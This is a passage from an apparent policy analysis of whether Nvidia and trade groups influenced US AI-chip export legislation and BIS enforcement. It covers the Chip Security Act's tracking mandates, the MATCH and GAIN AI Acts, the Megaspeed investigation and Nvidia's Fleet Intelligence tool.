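The dates make it harder to show that industry pressure, mainly from SIA, lengthened the deadlines, as Rehman assumes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a tracked-changes version dated 15 July, already gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days for basic tracking. It also listed inspections, company certifications and pings as acceptable mechanisms. Trade groups including SIA and TechNet sent their joint letter to the committee six days later, on 21 July. In the letter, they asked for a review of technical feasibility and standards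 before Congress legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

That letter cannot have caused changes that were already in a draft. Earlier conversations may have caused them, since the trade groups thanked the committee for its outreach to industry, but the groups did not mention requesting a longer deadline. Legislators could also have had good technical reasons. According to Transformer, critics of the 180-day limit pointed out that major changes to chip architecture usually take two to three years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a systematic rollout might take as little as six months. A legislator who heard both views could reasonably have settled on a year.

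The change from "shall" to "may" fits the industry's campaign better. The House draft of July 2025 still required Commerce to mandate any further mechanism it found appropriate. The softer wording appeared only after the trade groups had objected to technical mandates. However, the change may have had other causes, and the trade groups wanted much more than this.

Rehman correctly warns that stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after enactment, but they could have taken three years under the original text, so the longer schedule adds only one year. The bill is weakened more by allowing Commerce to find a mechanism appropriate and still decline to require it.

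The new trigger for reports improves enforcement. Under the original text, a company that never looked into a chip's whereabouts might never find the credible information it had to report. The March text requires a report when a check fails to clear a chip, so companies are less able to avoid reporting by not investigating.

The committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a vote of 42–0. SIA had come out against the bill three weeks earlier, but neither account records any committee member voting against it.

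### A further revision in June 2026

Huizenga then filed another version for the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under this version, the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks, which the March text had required. Commerce would first have 210 days to recommend a set of mechanisms, in consultation with companies, academics and security specialists, and its later requirements would have to follow those recommendations.

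The amendment also allowed Commerce to waive any requirement if it found, together with other departments, that tracking placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests. Commerce would also have to find that its existing powers had not dealt with competition from untracked foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft required seven days' notice for a waiver, so the later text gave Congress more time to object.

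Some of the amendment's clauses would strengthen the original bill's enforcement. A breach of the Act would count as a breach of export control law. Commerce could also demand information for its records from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips, not just licence holders.

One deletion matches a public request from industry more closely than any of the March changes. Shortly before the committee met, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade group, objected in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the latest version raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". He argued that even a hint that customers' work would be reported to the US government would alarm friendly countries. The June amendment's list of methods to study omits the phrase. ITI's gain is limited, however, because Commerce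 could still study such methods under a clause that covers any other method it considers appropriate.

### Public doubts and private assurances about feasibility

In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, issued on 3 March 2026, Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) president John Neuffer said that SIA could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He added that SIA's members opposed the illicit diversion of their chips.

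In November 2026, Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave MIT Technology Review an account that conflicts with this. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives, who had worked with him on the technical questions, told him the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

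Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, so his account warrants some caution. His account and SIA's statement could also both be true. SIA speaks for many companies, and a smaller chip designer may find it hard to do what Nvidia can. A mechanism that works in a laboratory may also be untested across thousands of data centres. But SIA objected to mechanisms on the chip itself, and since July 2025 the House had been working with a draft that also allowed inspections and did not direct Commerce to require new hardware.

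Nvidia may have publicly conceded part of the point. *The Chip Security Act*, a lobbying document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". This claim is weaker than the one Foster reported, because a company can believe a product is feasible to develop without being ready to supply it. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, has since made the broad claim of infeasibility harder to defend.

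If Foster's account is right, Nvidia gave an accurate answer to a legislator who asked detailed technical questions, while its trade association raised doubts in public. Members of Congress without Foster's contacts would have heard mainly the doubts. That resembles information capture, but the accurate information reached one of the bill's main sponsors, and the committee advanced the bill despite the doubts.

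A former SIA official, whom CBS News did not name, attributed the association's position to Nvidia's influence. The official claimed that Nvidia had come to dominate SIA and had even overruled statements that acknowledged national security concerns. SIA did not respond to CBS News. However, its March statement expresses understanding of policymakers' interest in smuggling, so if Nvidia could block such statements, it did not always do so.

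Researchers at IAPS have estimated what tracking would cost. Transformer reported their figure of less than $1 million for the firmware update, plus 100 to 500 servers to send the pings, at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million to 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year.

The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. The servers would be cheap by comparison, even if the researchers' cost estimate were off by a factor of ten. However, that cost estimate leaves out the investigators needed to follow up failed checks, and IAPS staff have themselves argued for location verification.

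### Security, trust and lost sales

In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips should have no backdoors and no kill switches for disabling them remotely, because hackers could exploit both. It compared a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have let US officials decipher private calls. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* reported these comments and noted that the bill would require location verification but no kill switch.

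Nvidia's concern had some basis in the original text, which directed Commerce to examine ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. That would include disabling them remotely. But the July 2025 House draft already provided that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch, so the House sponsors had addressed this objection before Nvidia made its statement.

The Action Fund replies that software could run a ping check through the same secure channels that Nvidia already uses for attestation. The check would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and could not read the customer's data or slow the chip down. This reply addresses the concern about kill switches well but is weaker on general security, since any software that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another target. The bill's sponsors seem to have taken that risk seriously, because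 every version directed Commerce to consider whether new mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities.

Trade groups worry at least as much about how customers would see the chips. Flynn called foreign fears about American technology unfounded but argued that a government mandate would feed them and that Chinese companies would advertise their own products as free of tracking. China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips, Export Compliance Daily reported. The think tank CSIS made a milder version of the argument in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, warning that measures like the Chip Security Act could erode trust in US chips unless Congress calibrated them carefully.

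The Action Fund answers that companies would hold the location data and notify officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This reassurance is too strong because, from its first version on, the bill let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip and demand the information to maintain it. A foreign customer therefore has reason to think that the US government may know where its chips are. Whether the customer would then buy Chinese chips depends on how good those chips are.

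Industry executives predicted a "chilling effect" on export deals, especially from mandatory tracking, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Supporters of tracking predict that officials who can check where chips are will approve larger sales to countries such as Malaysia, which they might otherwise restrict for fear of smuggling. Neither side has offered sales data from a comparable mandate.

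ITI instead proposed giving BIS more money and staff, which suggests the industry did not oppose all enforcement. But without tracking data, the added officials would still depend on companies to tell them where the chips are.

### Lobbying in favour of tracking

In June 2026, six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. They argued that stronger verification would bring chipmakers faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. NBC News saw the letter, and Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* (2026) quoted NBC's report.

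The Act could bring business to companies that sell tracking, so they fit the role of Yandle's bootleggers, although their gain is uncertain. Commerce could satisfy the Act with inspections or company statements, and Huizenga's June amendment states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. A company that sells tracking hardware would have wanted a narrower list of acceptable methods.

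Other supporters had policy aims. The day before the House committee met, the advocacy group FDD Action urged committee members to back the bill as national security legislation (*Action Alert*, 2026). The Action Fund presented the bill as a way to keep powerful chips out of foreign adversaries' hands. CBS News reported spending figures for Nvidia and SIA but not for any of the supporters, so its figures cannot show which side spent more.

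### The toolmakers and the MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act in early April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would have banned two kinds of chipmaking equipment from all of China: immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and cryogenic etching tools, which carve fine structures into chips at very low temperatures. The bill also named five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and would have required the Commerce Department to presume against any licence to supply them with equipment or spare parts or to service their existing machines.

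On 16 April the sponsors circulated a revised draft that dropped cryogenic etching tools from the country-wide ban and softened the presumption against licences for servicing. Tom's Hardware reported significant opposition to the two provisions but did not name the opponents.

Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and ASML had the strongest motives to object to the bill. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate cryogenic etching, and the servicing rule threatened ASML's maintenance contracts in Chinese factories. The governments of the Netherlands and Japan, where ASML and Tokyo Electron are based, may also have objected. Both declined to comment publicly on the bill, but US attempts to control foreign-made equipment have caused friction with allies before.

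The change on etching tools was also smaller than it looks. BIS rules already restricted what factories making advanced chips could buy, so the draft restored unrestricted sales of these tools only to less advanced factories. The public may have lost little from the change, and a critic alleging capture would have to show otherwise.

Baumgartner followed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text. It requires a licence for all servicing of restricted equipment in key Chinese factories. It calls for allied countries to adopt a presumption of denial for equipment exports to those factories, but only a licence requirement for servicing.

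Another clause complicates this reading. It would require officials to certify to Congress each year that export licences face a presumption of denial and that servicing licences face review "under the same standard". If that phrase refers to the presumption of denial, most of the concession disappears. If it means only that the United States and its allies apply the same test, ASML may be able to keep servicing many of its machines. The officials who write the regulations would have to choose between the two readings, and toolmakers would have a strong incentive to lobby them for the second.

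The substitute also gave allies more time. The original bill would have extended U.S. controls to foreign toolmakers if their governments had not acted within 150 days. The substitute allows 240 days and one extension of up to 60, which could double the time before the controls apply. The Act would expire after five years.

American toolmakers may have mixed feelings about the MATCH Act. They would lose Chinese sales, but US rules already restrict them more than Dutch and Japanese rules restrict their rivals, and the Act aims to make those rules equal. The substitute bars Commerce from using the extension in a way that harms US companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries. Applied Materials and ASML could therefore lobby on the same bill but want different things from it.

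### A defeat in 2025 and an agreement in 2026

The GAIN AI Act is the clearest case of the industry getting a result it asked for. In a letter dated 5 September 2025, Neuffer (2025) asked congressional leaders to leave the measure out of the final National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Members of Congress try to attach other measures to this bill because it nearly always passes. In December the bill did not include the GAIN AI Act, and *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, described the omission as a major win for Nvidia.

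Neuffer had substantive objections. The Act would have required exporters to certify that no buyer in the United States wanted the chips, and he argued that any American could then block a sale indefinitely just by signalling interest. He also complained that the Act would extend controls to chips for gaming consoles and to more than 140 additional countries, and would make applicants publish confidential information about prices and customers. His letter does not address the fear among the Act's supporters that American chips would strengthen China's military.

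The case is limited evidence of capture for several reasons. The White House also lobbied against the measure. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for scarce chips, so Congress was choosing between large companies with competing commercial interests. The Act also concerned who could buy chips first, and its defeat did not remove any monitoring.

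Eastland reported that Senator Jim Banks, who championed the bill, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Nvidia disclosed roughly that much lobbying spending on all subjects in 2025, so it probably spent less on this bill.

A year later, however, leaders in both chambers agreed to put the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act into the defence bill. According to Eastland's sources, the three changed only minimally in the final negotiations. As of 4 December 2026, neither chamber had voted on the final text and negotiators had not released it, so outsiders could not yet tell whether reporting failed checks would be mandatory, as it was in March, or optional, as it was in June.

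News reports attributed the new momentum partly to security concerns about Huang's personal ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Democrats had also just won both chambers, in part by campaigning against the AI industry.

But the bills had gained support well before November. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January. As introduced, that bill would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. The version in the December agreement would ban the sales outright for at least 18 months, so the measure became stricter while Nvidia was lobbying at close to its highest known level.

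The White House also changed its position. In 2025 it worked to remove the GAIN AI Act. In November 2026 it added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act on Chinese use of overseas data centres, and officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Two episodes are too few to establish a cause, but they are consistent with Nvidia's influence in Congress having depended heavily on its ally in the White House.

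In both years, negotiators settled the matter in private, as part of a much larger bill. When negotiators drop a measure from a defence bill this way, voters may never learn who removed it or why. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued in the Wall Street Journal report that Congress should vote on the three bills separately. Separate votes would have put each member's position on record.

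### Access, delay, dilution and defeat

The industry's access is well documented. Huang visited the Capitol in December 2025, days before the defence bill came out without the GAIN AI Act. SIA honoured the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at an event in March, and CBS News reported that former officials described frequent calls to Lutnick from Teter. Campaign donations look less important. SIA's political arm gave $11,000 over ten years to Representative Michael McCaul and $2,500 to Representative Gregory Meeks. Both belong to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which later advanced the tracking bill that SIA opposed.

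The delay in enacting the Chip Security Act has set back chip tracking more than the longer deadline has. Huizenga had drafted the Act as an amendment to the previous year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). If Congress had enacted the original text in December 2025, basic tracking would have been due by about June 2026. If it enacts a one-year deadline in December 2026, tracking will be due by December 2027. Later enactment accounts for twelve of the 18 months between those dates, and the longer deadline accounts for six. The industry wanted the delay and asked for more study before any mandate, but Congress often takes more than a year to pass a bill even without lobbying.

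Later drafts also weakened the bills. Commerce gained discretion over further tracking mechanisms and, in the June version, over reports of failed checks. The ban on equipment became narrower, and toolmakers got more time. For most of these changes, the evidence meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. These changes moved policy towards the industry's interest, but no document links them to a company's request, and some may have made the rules more workable.

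The industry defeated a bill outright once, when it had the White House's support against the GAIN AI Act. It failed to stop the tracking bill in committee or keep it out of the December 2026 agreement. But the bill lets the Commerce Department choose among pings, inspections and company statements, so companies that lost in Congress can still ask the department for the least demanding option.

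## What experts and former officials report about influence on the regulator

Companies influence agencies through calls, meetings and technical advice. Unlike changes to a bill, most of these leave no public record, so the evidence is largely what people say they saw. Researchers have interviewed AI policy experts and studied companies' public statements to officials. In late 2026, journalists and congressional committees also gathered accounts from inside the Commerce Department, along with some documents to check them against.

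### Interviews with AI policy experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and five were with researchers. The other ten were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. One interview was with a group, so more than 17 people took part.

The lead author showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ones mattered most for AI. Two of the researchers drew up codes for the answers, the other two applied them separately to the transcripts, and the first two settled disagreements.

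| Means of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Social or technical status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Burying officials in information | 1 |
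| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

Most interviewees feared that industry would leave the United States with weak AI rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and self-regulation in place of law. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the form of capture Stigler described. Few talked about enforcement, probably because there were hardly any AI rules to enforce in early 2024. One interviewee said enforcement against technology companies had been lax for years because officials did not understand what was happening. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

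Two interviewees said that large companies can have more control over a trade association's decisions, and another called apparent industry consensus the biggest channel of influence. The former Semiconductor Industry Association official similarly complained to CBS News about Nvidia's dominance.

The counts do not measure how much each channel changes policy, and a difference of one interview between two channels is not meaningful. The questions were about developers of general-purpose AI, and none of the interviewees is described as an export control official, so applying the answers to chip designers and BIS is an inference.

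### What companies tell officials in public

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in public comments. They collected 2,664 substantial replies to 40 federal requests for comment on AI from ten agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each reply cited, and compared replies of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

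Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. This does not refute Wagner's theory, which concerns sheer volume, because the study held comment length constant and excluded attached reports. It also counted citations, but a chip designer's most persuasive evidence may be its own unpublished test results. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to their associations.

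Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. When businesses did, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

Congressional hearings give industry another public channel for influence. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often used and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead in order to protect American values. Senators often repeated witnesses' claims without the caveats. OpenAI's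 chief executive, Sam Altman, said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at a later hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

The study shows that industry and senators talked about AI in similar terms, but it is weaker evidence about who persuaded whom. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the third hearing that the "AI genie" was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first. The largest claim about benefits, a value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from an academic, Stuart Russell.

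### Where BIS gets its money and its facts

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. BIS therefore cannot bill Nvidia for reviewing its exports and depends on money from Congress. This keeps the agency from relying on applicants for income, but its budget does not grow when applications do.

Officials told Reuters that BIS's backlog of licence applications in 2025 was the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up*. Important posts were vacant, and experienced staff had left in a government-wide push for retirements. BIS reportedly took 38 days to answer an application in 2023 and far longer by 2025. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported a bill to give BIS more staff, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee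 has considered another to modernise the bureau's computer systems.

BIS gets some of its outside technical advice from technical advisory committees, whose members come from industry, academia and government. The committees advise on questions such as the performance level at which a control should apply, and they close part of their meetings to the public to discuss sensitive material. Chip companies thus have a legitimate route to the officials who set the thresholds, but outsiders cannot respond to what the companies say in closed sessions. In April 2026, Rep. Michael McCaul spoke in support of his bill to reform the committees and enforce a presumption of denial for sensitive exports, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026).

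Jobs in industry are another possible channel of influence, as Laffont and Tirole argued. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this channel mattered for AI in early 2024, though several expected more movement between government and industry once AI rules took effect. Their examples came from Congress and Europe, not BIS. In one, the top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. The complaints about BIS that emerged in 2026 mainly concern calls and meetings with serving officials.

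### Accounts from inside the Commerce Department

The most serious accusations come from people who spoke to CBS News anonymously because they feared reprisals. *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, published in November 2026, relies on four former officials. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published on 3 December, relies on four people familiar with the department's enforcement arm. The two groups may overlap, so there could be fewer than eight sources. Their accusations concern Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Nvidia's general counsel Teter and Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS.

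| Claim | Basis | Reply or independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials cut back 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives | Anonymous | Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that he interfered "completely false" |
| Investigators took cases to the FBI because their own department had blocked them | Anonymous | Prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, who denies the charges, but this does not show why the FBI joined the case |
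| Teter at times called Lutnick and Kessler several times a day | Anonymous | Nvidia described Teter as forthright and respectful |
| The department put Nvidia's success ahead of national security | One anonymous former official, describing what colleagues believed | No document |
| The department stopped adding companies to the Entity List | Anonymous, but public records agree | The Federal Register shows no additions for more than a year after 9 October 2025 |

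Outsiders can fully check only one of the claims, which is broadly right but was exaggerated in the retelling. The December report put the gap in Entity List additions at 18 months. Going by the Federal Register date, it was less than 14, because the department announced the next addition in November 2026. The witnesses may also have had grievances, since enforcement staff have a reason to blame an official who overruled them. Still, several people described the same pattern, and an enforcement official who spoke out publicly could have lost their career.

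### What the licence records show

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on chip licences, which BIS does not normally release. Its chairman, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to do so. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868. The approved share was

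879,868 ÷ 3,400,000 ≈ 26%.

Four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31% of the total, according to figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. Commerce replied that it was following a January 2026 rule that replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

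Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) described what the January rule requires of applicants. A company must show that its exports will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product's performance and security. Officials must judge the first two conditions largely on information from the seller and the buyer.

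On their own, the records are weak evidence of capture. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, although some of the rest may have been pending rather than refused. Lenient licensing also predates Nvidia's large lobbying effort. McCaul said in January 2023 that BIS had refused less than 1% of China licences in an earlier six-month period, according to ExecutiveGov's *Rep. Mike McCaul Launches Review of Commerce Agency Over Export Control Licenses* (2023). Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been very few shipments, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there. Other departments' written objections that BIS had overruled would be more informative than the totals.

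### The government's share of chip sales

When President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, he said the government would collect 25%. He justified the sales by saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep US companies ahead, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). In January, the White House introduced new export rules and a mechanism for collecting the money, Tom's Hardware reported.

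A charge for granting the licence could breach the fee ban in the 2018 Act, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The White House instead imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips. The H200 incurs this tariff because TSMC makes it in Taiwan and the testing requirement brings it through the United States on its way to China. The ban on licence fees remains in force, and the government collects its share under tariff law. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that a tariff aimed at chips bound for China is neither a licence fee nor an export tax.

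The government collects the tariff only if the sales go ahead. On chips with a customs value of $1 billion, it would collect $250 million. BIS does not keep the revenue, so its officials have no direct financial stake. But a president who has promised the public a share of the sales has a reason to dislike refusals, even if no company lobbies him. The tariff gives the White House and the chip designers a common interest in approvals, which is a conflict of interest within government whether or not it leads to capture.

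### The Megaspeed investigation

The Singapore company Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement on the case by the Commerce and Justice departments. According to the statement, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it noticed signs of diversion, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, while BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

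According to a New York Times report summarised in IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, Teter emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025 to ask for a meeting and said Kessler had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined. Some worried that the contact could compromise the case, because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. When they forwarded the email to Kessler, he told them to follow the regulations. Nvidia said its contacts with officials were meant to provide information and seek guidance.

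Over the same period, BIS staff on the case received instructions to send all requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US' probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. People familiar with the matter said no other company received this treatment. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work.

The case also shows how much BIS relied on Nvidia for facts. Nvidia told the government that its own inspections had found Megaspeed's hardware where it was supposed to be. According to Business Today, Bloomberg then analysed trade records and found that Nvidia's count had missed 50,000 chips sold through partner companies. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips were there. Counting chips sold through partners is difficult, and the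 error may have been innocent, but an agency that accepted the first count would have cleared a data centre based on incomplete figures from the seller.

Testimony in December 2026 settled little. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he testified that he had learned of government investigations into the company "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he heard about the "no sell" listing. Teter answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Mast said afterwards that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip maker.

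Under Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, the case has evidence of contact and a plausible harm to the public, since Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List until November 2026. It lacks a proven link between the two. The Justice Department requested the pause, and agencies often suspend an administrative inquiry to avoid interfering with a criminal one. The New York Times report did not establish that Nvidia improperly influenced the decision.

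### Presidential policy and lack of staff as explanations

If BIS went easy on Nvidia's customers because the president had decided it should, critics could call the policy unwise, but the agency would have been obeying an elected leader. Trump announced the H200 decision himself, which fits this explanation, as does the breadth of the halt in Entity List additions. The administration also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*. Sparing all of them might have been necessary to avoid conflict with China, but not to do Nvidia a favour.

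Presidential policy explains the Megaspeed case less well. The Business Times relayed an Axios report that Trump had authorised a crackdown on suspected diverters three times in 2026 and that Lutnick had repeatedly obstructed it. Axios relied on unnamed officials, some of whom may have been Lutnick's rivals. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the record that Treasury and other departments had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed "for months" and that "Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). In November, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its new rule on remote access to chips (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). The administration would have had less reason to have the rule written outside Commerce if it had trusted the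 department to carry out its policy.

Industry can also influence a president's policy. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren suggested that Nvidia owed some of its access to donations, including a $25 million pledge for a White House ballroom (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The donations alone are not evidence that Nvidia got anything in return. Technical claims may have mattered more. Representative John Moolenaar argued in a letter that the Huawei performance gains Trump had reportedly relied on came from illegally obtained chips (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). If a chip designer had supplied the claims about Huawei knowing they were misleading, that would be information capture of the White House, but Moolenaar's reported complaint did not address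 who had made the claims.

Lack of staff explains some of BIS's delays better than capture does. The 2025 backlog held up Nvidia's H20 licences, which a regulator captured by Nvidia would have wanted to clear first. Kessler had also urged staff to limit direct contact with companies and to log every meeting in a central spreadsheet, so his control over the Megaspeed file may partly reflect how he ran the whole bureau. But a shortage of investigators does not explain why one company got a special procedure, or why BIS made no further progress on a case for which, according to Business Today, it already had enough evidence.

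Another possible explanation is private interest. Lutnick used to lead the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, which his sons now run. One of its clients will operate a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips for a Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. This connection does not show that private interest affected any decision.

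Capture is therefore a plausible explanation for the delay over Megaspeed, a weaker one for the H200 licences and an unconvincing one for the licence backlog. Evidence from Lutnick could change that assessment. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December 2026 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The most useful documents would be the Justice Department's request for the pause, Kessler's instructions to his staff and the other departments' proposals to blacklist Megaspeed, because their dates would show whether decisions changed after Nvidia made contact.

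## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: a monitoring tool run by the monitored company

Fleet Intelligence is the closest existing example of industry-funded monitoring of AI hardware. Nvidia wrote the software, pays for the service and runs the servers that collect the data. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia had vouched for a customer's chips after a count that missed 50,000 of them. BIS would now get measurements as well as Nvidia's assurances, but it would still get the measurements through Nvidia.

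### From optional software to a condition of supply

In December 2025, Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service to help customers catch overheating, faults and wasted capacity. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partner status brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. The announcement of 30 November extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

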